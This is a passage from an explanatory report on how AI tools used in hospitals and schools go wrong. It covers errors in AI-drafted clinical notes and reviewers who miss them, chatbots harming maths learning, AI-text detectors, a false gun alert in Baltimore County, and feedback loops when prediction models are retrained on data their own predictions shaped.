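This is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the specialists' notes wholesale, but weaker evidence that they never copied a mistake. If the chatbot usually suggests what the specialist would have decided anyway, copying would barely change the notes, and a few copied errors would be hard to detect among hundreds of ordinary ones. The specialists still questioned each patient themselves, which gave them a chance to notice a wrong suggestion, a chance that someone checking a finished document may not have.

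### Errors in notes and discharge summaries

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Similar tools draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. A clinician normally checks and signs the draft. If the clinician misses an error, the next doctor will probably take it as fact.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in experiments with AI-written notes. They found a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the consultation, in 1.47% of the sentences. The notes left out relevant information at a rate of 3.45%. Better prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates that earlier research had reported for human note-takers.

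A small error rate per sentence can still affect many notes. If hallucinations occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a note of 30 sentences would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 36%.

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the true share of affected notes would be lower, and many errors would be trivial. But a clinician who signs 20 notes a day could still expect to encounter hallucinations regularly.

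*Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed posts about AI scribes in clinicians' forums on Reddit. Posters described invented content, missing details and words attributed to the wrong speaker, as well as rigid templates, pressure from billing requirements and too little time to check the notes. Nobody verified these accounts, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post, so the posts can't show how common the problems are. They do suggest that a clinician who is short of time might sign a note containing an error they would otherwise have corrected.

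#### Which errors do reviewers miss?

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department that analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with drafts from a language model. The trial compared these drafts with the doctors' final versions. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

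The numbers are small, but the difference is large and plausible. A doctor who has just treated a child will notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary medical language. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. None of the errors in the final records was serious, and families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the ordinary ones. Still, the trial gives reason not to assume that a heavily edited draft is safe, since most of the drafts had been edited and most of the wrong abbreviations remained.

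Omissions may be even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to remember something that is not on the page. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a pilot at Stanford in which physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI summaries. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. These figures include only the omissions that the physicians noticed.

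In a pilot at NYU Langone, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the text in AI-drafted summaries than in physician-written ones. Yet senior doctors found more errors in the summaries that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Together, the lighter editing and extra errors suggest that polished writing made the junior doctors less careful. NYU Langone then linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. Reviewers can now check a suspicious fact more quickly, but they still have to notice that it is suspicious.

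#### Are doctors' own summaries any better?

Doctors also make mistakes when they write summaries themselves, and studies differ on whether their summaries or AI's are better. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that two reviewers at a Dutch hospital both trusted 95.5% of physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of AI versions for the same patients. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors there would have approved 92% of AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinicians' summaries. Reviewers in both studies did not know whether a clinician or AI had written each summary. The hospitals used different tools and asked different questions, so other hospitals can't assume that either result will apply to them.

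Review can also remove useful material. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, summarised in the urgent-care journal JUCM, AI drafts that physicians had edited scored higher than notes physicians wrote themselves. But the edited drafts scored slightly lower for completeness than the unedited ones (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5).

AI drafts may save less time than doctors think. More than 65% of the Stanford physicians thought the tool saved them time, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes per summary and was not statistically significant. They did report less exhaustion. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, found that editing AI drafts saved about a minute per discharge summary, with a confidence interval from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Referrals took longer with AI drafts.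 If a hospital gave its doctors more patients because it expected a large saving, it would take away time they need to check the drafts.

### How better drafts can leave more errors

The number of errors that reach the record depends on both the drafts and the review. If a share *e* of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share that remains is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

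Suppose a hospital's first drafting tool makes an error in 10% of drafts. Reviewers see errors often, stay alert and catch 80% of them, so 2.0% of final documents contain an error. The hospital then buys a better tool, which makes an error in 4% of drafts. Reviewers start to skim and catch only 40%, so 2.4% of final documents contain an error. The table gives these invented figures for 1,000 drafts, along with two other cases.

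| Tool and review | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, alert reviewers | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Better tool, reviewers who skim | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Better tool, reviewers as alert as before | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Excellent tool, no review | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the better tool, reviewers have to catch at least half of the errors to match the old result. But the problem does not simply get worse as tools improve. A tool that makes errors in only 1% of drafts, as in the last row, would beat the original arrangement even if nobody checked its work. The danger may be greatest when a tool is accurate enough that people check it less carefully but still makes too many errors to be used unchecked.

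Reviewers' catch rate can fall even when they are as careful as before, if a new model makes fewer of the errors they catch easily. Suppose 100 drafts contain six unsupported additions and four wrong abbreviations, and reviewers catch each kind at the rate seen in the children's emergency trial. They would catch about six of the ten errors and miss four. If a new model made no unsupported additions but got the same four abbreviations wrong, equally careful reviewers would catch only about one error. Their catch rate would fall from about 60% to 27%, although the final documents would contain about three errors instead of four.

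A hospital therefore needs to count the errors that remain in signed documents, which it could do by having someone compare a sample with the original records or recordings. Counting edits would not be enough, because a drop in edits could mean better drafts, less careful reviewers or both.

### Patients who use a chatbot on their own

A patient at home usually has no clinician to check the model's answer, and must also decide what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues tested how well people manage this in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the UK public. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and what care the person needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

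When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some participants did not tell the model about important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in their answer. A person without medical training may not know that a detail matters, or which of three suggested conditions fits best.

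Tests with patients simulated by software did not predict these failures, which is a reason for caution about other results from such tests. However, the participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better than someone working from a written description. Newer models may also ask better follow-up questions. Even so, the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% shows that a model's own score can be a poor guide to how much it will help a patient.

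The chatbot that Tao and colleagues tested led the interview, asking questions for about three and a half minutes. This design may reduce the problem of missing symptoms. Patients who used the chatbot alone had similar results to patients whom staff helped. But those who used it alone then saw a specialist, and the trial did not test what they would have decided by themselves.

### Losing the skill to work without the model

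Relying on a good tool may also weaken the skills clinicians need when it is wrong or unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen, and in one trial Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

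Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was not randomised. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much ability. They might instead have become less attentive without the AI's highlights, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

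Even if the software caused the whole fall in detection, patients could still benefit overall, though those examined without AI would be worse off. As a rough illustration, suppose the software raises detection by 14.4 percentage points when it is on, as in the trial, and lowers it by 6 when it is off. Detection would then improve overall if doctors used the software in more than about 29% of procedures (6 ÷ (14.4 + 6) ≈ 0.29). The two figures come from different clinics with different starting rates, so the true threshold could be quite different.

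AI Consult may have had the opposite effect on skill. Korom and colleagues found that among clinicians who used the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. They suggest that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. This may be right, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoided a red response. The study did not test them with the tool switched off.

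If the two tools affect skill differently, timing could be the reason. AI Consult comments after the clinician has recorded a judgement, so it works somewhat like a teacher marking an answer. The colonoscopy software often points out a growth before the doctor has found it. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two designs directly. A hospital could check for loss of skill by occasionally testing its clinicians without the tool, preferably on recorded cases so that no patient goes without its help.

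## What goes wrong when schools put AI into teaching, marking and security?

Pupils who rely on AI may never learn a skill in the first place, whereas clinicians may lose one they already have. A hospital needs a correct diagnosis, whoever makes it, but a teacher who sets 20 equations already knows the answers and wants pupils to learn by working them out. A pupil who uses a chatbot to solve them can get all 20 right and still end up worse at algebra.

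Schools also use AI to make decisions about pupils, such as who may have cheated or be carrying a gun. Both the software's errors and how adults respond to them matter a great deal.

### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how generative AI affects learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn term of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised on set problems and sat an exam on very similar ones without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

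The team assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the help pupils had while practising:

- The control group had the textbook and their notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Its hidden instructions contained the problem and told the model to tutor the pupil.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same window and the same model. The instructions also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, and told the model to give hints but never the full answer.

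*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the scores in full. Scores in the table are out of 100, and each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop was 5.4 points, though allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but pupils who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had only books. A teacher who judged GPT Tutor by the practice scores would have thought it more than doubled what pupils could do.

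The pupils also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

#### Copying did more harm than wrong answers

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong, so its mistakes could have caused the harm. When the researchers asked GPT Base each problem ten times, it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of its answers.

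Bastani and colleagues found no sign that pupils had learned faulty methods from the model. If they had, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was wrong. The model's errors did lower practice scores, and arithmetic slips lowered them about as much as faulty reasoning did, even though pupils should find slips easier to spot. Many pupils were probably copying without checking. Their messages support this, because pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly attempted the problem themselves or asked for help with a step.

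Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, which means fewer wrong answers but gives students more reason to copy.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the solutions and withheld them from pupils. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding them did more to protect learning, but the experiment did not test the two changes separately. The exam also came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether pupils who used GPT Base later caught up.

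Both chatbots used the same model in the same school, so the difference in harm arose at integration. The safer version took more work because teachers had to write notes for every practice problem. Pupils also couldn't switch to another chatbot during the study, because the researchers supplied the laptops and restricted them to the assigned one. At home, a pupil who tires of hints can open another chatbot and get the answer.

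#### Hints are not always better than answers

A later trial complicates the case for withholding answers. Among 199 US college students, those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe the trial in the November 2026 edition of AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review of research ("K-12" is the US term for schooling up to about age 18).

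The two results may be compatible. The college students got feedback on their own attempts, while many of the Turkish pupils asked for the answer without attempting the problem. GPT Tutor's hints came from teachers who knew where pupils went wrong, whereas the model generated the hints in the college trial. A school probably can't make a chatbot safe just by telling it to hold back answers.

### Does this happen in ordinary schoolwork?

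*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for the same pattern without running an experiment, using 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a maths practice platform that US students use from about age ten to college. Students can easily paste its text problems into a chatbot, but problems that depend on graphs were harder to enter. If students were using chatbots to skip the work, the data for the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release.

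When unsupervised, older students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. On supervised questions that tested what they had retained, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% for text problems relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would, for example, lower a score of 80% to 75%.

The researchers could not see which students used a chatbot, and some other change might have affected only the text problems. But copying easily explains both the shorter practice and the weaker results under supervision, and any other explanation would have to account for both.

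AI can also help students learn when they use it differently. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 US undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. The students with AI did better when tested on the topic without it, and still had a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI to explain the material and faded among those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

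Walker and colleagues report a randomised trial with younger pupils, in which 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England studied two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. The pupils who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. They nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, so a school that chose its tools by surveying pupils could easily pick the one that taught them least.

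### How good is the evidence?

There is plenty of research on AI in education, but little of it can show how a tool affects learning. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues examined over 800 papers for the March 2026 edition of their Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested a tool for pupils in US schools, and very few tested tools for teachers there.

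That gap has begun to close. The November edition of Walker and colleagues' review included 52 strong papers, and five of the new ones tested tools that pupils in US schools used themselves. But most of the new trials took place in universities, and few followed students for long. The reviewers could not yet tell whether any gains last.

Summaries of weaker studies report much better results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) covers an audit of 39 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All 39 favoured AI, but the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a new review found recent meta-analyses "fatally flawed". Pooling more studies does not help if many of them measure pupils' work while the pupils still have the tool, since GPT Base would look like a success on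 that measure.

Schwartz (2026) reviewed newer research for the US newspaper Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and found some uses more promising than others, with caveats on almost all of them. The table shows several larger trials with school pupils that Walker and colleagues summarise. Some results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

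| Use of AI | Pupils | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided chatbot in maths lessons, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Maths scores rose by 0.26 SD, and by more among pupils who were already stronger |
| Software that chose the order of programming exercises, Taiwan | 770 | Scores on an exam without AI rose by 0.15 SD |
| Live suggestions to human tutors, US | 1,800 | Mastery of topics rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, with the largest gains under weaker tutors |
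| Automated feedback on essays, Brazil | About 19,000 | Essay scores rose, and adding human graders brought no further gain |
| Hints and explanations in a maths platform, US | 6,997 | Practice slowed down, with no overall gain on a later test |

In Sierra Leone, pupils worked in pairs towards objectives their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. The trial compared this whole arrangement with ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the pair work and discussion. The platform in the US trial also offered explanations, but its hints helped on only one practised item, and only when pupils had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.

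Teachers' involvement may matter more than the type of tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed their own AI tools for their courses. Students did better in supervised, in-person exams. Because the instructors built many different tools, the average result doesn't show which ones a school should copy. It also may not apply to children, who may need more structure than university students.

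### When teachers delegate to AI

Teachers can also hand over to AI work that pupils benefit from. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested this in a randomised trial in 2025 (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). Alp Sungu, who led the trial, had also worked on the GPT Tutor experiment.

*Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in a private chain of middle and high schools in Turkey. Some teachers received an assistant based on GPT-4o and adapted to the national curriculum, while the rest carried on as usual. Over ten weeks, the teachers with the assistant used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

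Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The fall was larger when the teacher had already used AI more heavily. Walker and colleagues say nobody had told the pupils that their teachers were using the assistant, so a dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the fall.

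Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's commentary on the trial, reports that these pupils fell by 0.129 standard deviations in achievement and 0.183 in confidence. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly. The exams came from outside the schools, so lenient or harsh marking by the teachers can't explain the difference.

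Barshay explains that the researchers identified "lower-performing" teachers by their pupils' earlier marks. This proxy could partly pick out classes of weaker pupils instead of weaker teachers. The harm might then fall on pupils who have the most trouble learning from generic material, whoever teaches them.

#### What the teachers may have stopped doing

Kirschner reports that about two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for teaching materials, and that half of all conversations contained no more than two prompts. Few teachers can have used the assistant to revise the material much. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the output as a first draft and weaker ones used it unchanged. He also thinks that classes lost some of the teacher's own voice.

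Both ideas are plausible, but the team did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. A teacher could have accepted a worksheet after two prompts and then rewritten it by hand. Teachers in the comparison group were also free to use other AI tools. If many did, the trial may understate the effect of teaching with AI.

An earlier trial in England had more favourable results. Walker and colleagues report that teachers with ChatGPT spent 25 minutes (31%) less per week preparing lessons, with no detectable loss of quality. But the researchers assessed the lesson plans, not what pupils learned from them. A good lesson plan is weak evidence of a good lesson, just as better notes in the Kenyan clinics did not establish that patients recovered better.

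The live suggestions to tutors in the table above helped pupils of weaker tutors most, which is the opposite of the pattern with the Turkish assistant. One possible reason is that a tutor who gets a suggestion during a conversation still has to respond to the pupil, while a teacher who gets a finished worksheet can skip the planning. This is a guess, because the two trials also differed in country, subject and tool.

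### Marking and feedback

The evidence is more encouraging on feedback than on lesson materials. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 391 German pupils received comments on English essays from either GPT-4 or their teachers. The two groups revised their essays about equally well, and their later writing was also similar.

AI can also help people give more feedback. At a US university, teaching assistants who received AI-suggested comments gave nearly twice as much feedback in the same time, and reviewers rated it higher. Their students' revised essays scored higher, but the students did no better on a later test.

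These trials tested only comments, so a school can't assume that the same models mark fairly. A poor comment does little harm if the teacher corrects it or the pupil ignores it, but a wrong mark can decide which course a pupil may take. Comments can also be unfair. Barshay's column has reported that AI gives more praise and less criticism to Black students, and pupils who hear less about their mistakes get less help to improve.

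### Accusing pupils of using AI

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay may use an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model produced a text. The detector can mistake a pupil's own writing for a model's if the wording is similar, and it can miss a model's text that a pupil has edited to look human. A pupil who is wrongly accused may find it hard to prove that they wrote the essay unless they kept drafts.

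Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a school's 1,000 pupils each write 20 essays a year, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work. If no pupil cheats, the detector flags 200 essays. If a few do cheat, a large share of the flags may still be false, because honest essays far outnumber dishonest ones. Alerts for a rare disease are often false for the same reason, since most patients don't have it.

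Those 200 flags would probably not be spread evenly among pupils. A pupil with a plain, predictable style, perhaps because English is their second language, could trigger the detector several times. A teacher might then take the third flag as confirmation of the first two, although all three could come from the same weakness in the detector.

The harm arises when someone treats a detector's flag as proof. A teacher could instead ask the pupil to explain the essay or to write a short piece in class. Supervised writing also reveals the learning loss that the Turkish experiment measured, which a detector can't do even when it is right about who wrote the essay.

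### Predicting who will drop out

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) to give teachers a score for the pupil's risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system and found that it ranked pupils accurately by that risk, but they could not reliably establish that it had raised graduation rates.

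A score can't keep a pupil in school unless someone acts on it. The department said the predictions could lead to "critical interventions", but it gave schools no set guidance on what to do with the scores. No one systematically recorded what schools did, so it is hard to tell whether they ignored the scores, offered help that did not work, or had already identified the same pupils themselves.

Some invented numbers show why accuracy may matter less than the response. Suppose 100 pupils in a district will drop out without help. The system flags 80 of them, schools offer help to 30% of those, and the help works for one pupil in ten:

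80 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.4 pupils who stay.

A better model that flags 90 of the 100 raises this to 2.7. Keeping the original model but offering help to twice as many of the flagged pupils raises it to 4.8. If the help has no effect, even a perfect model keeps no additional pupils in school.

A score can also do harm if a teacher treats it as a final judgement and expects less of the pupil. Without a record of how teachers responded, the department could not have ruled this out either.

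### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

The Wisconsin scores may have led to too little action. In Baltimore County, Maryland, people acted on an alert that their colleagues had already cancelled.

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for objects that look like guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff in its central office review each alert, then either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes".

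On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The district's statement and the state inspector general's report, as described by The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, give the following sequence:

1. **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert flagged an image of Allen and sent out an alert. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received it.
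2. **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a school-safety officer from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
3. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, without noticing the cancellation.
4. **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local police station.
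5. **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Allen told The Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty snack bag. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said in an interview that ABC 17 News carried.

#### Which handover failed?

The hazard arose when the software mistook what Allen was holding. The company attributed the error to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Reviewers looked at the image and rejected the software's suggestion within two minutes, so they did not show automation bias.

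The harm became likely at the next handover, from the reviewers to the principal. The cancellation went out as a separate text message, which was easy to overlook while enlarging the video on a phone. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

The later handovers made things worse because people passed on the alarm without its status. The principal should have contacted the central office instead of the school's officer. The school's officer or the police station could have asked whether anyone had reviewed the alert, which someone in their own department had helped to cancel 11 minutes before the principal's call. By the time officers set out, the cancelled alert about an object had become a report of an armed person. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second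 guessing AI alert* describes footage of the officers beginning to doubt the alert at the scene.

The district and the company both said that the technology had worked as intended. That is a fair description of the detector if its job is to flag doubtful images for people to check, but not of the whole system, which should also ensure that a cancelled alert goes no further.

#### What would have prevented it?

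The district could send alerts to principals only after the central office has validated them. That would have prevented this incident, but in a real attack it would delay the principal's warning by a minute or two, and people could die as a result. Making a cancellation replace the original alert on every screen would avoid that delay, and nobody could then open the alert without seeing that it had been cancelled. The police station could also check with the central office before sending officers to an Omnilert report, though this too would slow the response to a real attack.

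Most of this system's alerts are false alarms. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and according to the inspector general, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A district that expects to cancel nearly every alert has good reason to make the cancellation at least as prominent as the warning.

The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of text messages, that the district review how many people receive them, and that training take place twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before turning the system on, but it could not produce attendance logs. Training would help, but a principal would still have to remember the procedure while looking at what may be a gun.

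#### Was the alert biased?

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software had shown no bias because it analyzes objects and movement, not a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because the healthcare tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race either, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were. An image detector that doesn't use race as an input could also make more mistakes with darker skin, or in the poor light around some schools.

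A better test would compare how often the software flags unarmed people of different races, adjusting for how often each group appears on camera. The district's thousands of cancelled alerts would be a good starting point. They would not show whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white pupils, which was the grandfather's other question.

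## How does a model in use change the data that it is judged and retrained on?

When reviewers in Baltimore County cancel a false gun alert, they label an image that a developer could use to retrain the detector. These labels would be fairly reliable, because an alert doesn't change what a pupil is holding. But a prediction about someone's future can change what happens to them. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a doctor may intervene, and the record will then show the outcome after the intervention.

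The AI lifecycle is a loop because using a model produces the data on which it is later tested and retrained. In this loop, the data change because people act on the model's predictions, not because of an outside cause such as a new scanner. Researchers call a prediction that affects its own outcome "performative", and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, explains that this effect complicates both training and evaluation.

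### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to cut back on radiotherapy for dying patients because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict from a tumour's growth rate whether a patient will live another six months, then treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but they are the ones who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

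Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Centre treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Centre treats only patients with predicted survival above 50% | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The new rule causes 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by outlook, goes up. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing ones.

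Before: (60/100 + 60/100) ÷ 2 = 0.60

After: (60/80 + 80/120) ÷ 2 = 0.71

The ranking improves because withholding treatment widened the gap between the groups.

A calibration check, which compares predicted percentages with actual ones, would at first reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the centre then retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20%, which would match the data and seem to justify the rule even more strongly.

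AUC can also rise without harm, if the gap between groups widens because patients with a good outlook do even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which explanation applies in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Before the model | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
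| Everyone treated | Treat patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has provably made no difference to outcomes, either because it changed nobody's treatment or because the treatment it changed had no effect.

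The argument is mathematical and the paper used no patient data, but its simulations show that harmful rules can raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects. Doctors also use real scores in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Such use could cause this kind of harm, but it is not evidence that the harm has occurred.

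Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how retraining could make a rule for withholding treatment permanent. In their hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The patient and others like them die without ECMO, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would never show it.

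### Predictions that look wrong because they worked

An alert that prompts good treatment can have the opposite problem. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose 100 patients trigger the alert, each with a 40% risk, so that 40 would develop low blood pressure without early treatment. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, and only 20 patients develop it. The alert has prevented 20 cases, but the records now show 80 apparent false alarms instead of 60.

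A hospital might switch the alert off because it seems unreliable. Retraining could have much the same result. The new model would learn that patients with these signs have a 20% risk. If the hospital's threshold were 30%, the alerts and the early treatment would stop, and cases would rise again. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals".

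Epic's original sepsis model caught only a third of sepsis cases in Michigan. Successful alerts probably explain little of that result, though van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest they might partly explain poor results like it. Suppose the model would have caught 60 of every 100 cases if nobody had responded to its alerts. For its catch rate to fall to a third, the alerts would have had to prevent 40 of those 60 cases, leaving 20 caught and 40 missed. That would be a remarkable success for alerts that often appear after sepsis has begun. The differing definitions of sepsis remain a more likely explanation.

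### What retraining does to a model in use

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated these loops with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked.

| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Clinicians act on a model that predicts death, then the hospital retrains it once | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
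| Clinicians act on a model that predicts kidney injury, then the hospital trains a new model to predict death | Specificity of the new model is 8% to 15% lower |
| Clinicians use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the first two scenarios, the team set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so the damage was more false alarms. For example, if specificity fell from 80% to 60%, false alarms among survivors would double.

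In the second scenario, preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, which weakens the recorded link between early signs of kidney trouble and death. A hospital can therefore spoil the data for a model it has not yet planned. When two models run together, acting on one prediction can make the other prediction outdated within hours. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that the second prediction would need freshly gathered data, which can be expensive or impractical.

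The ranges are wide because the damage depends on how clinicians respond, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. If clinicians often ignore a model's advice, as officers did in the Kenyan trial, the model would distort its own records less but also do less good.

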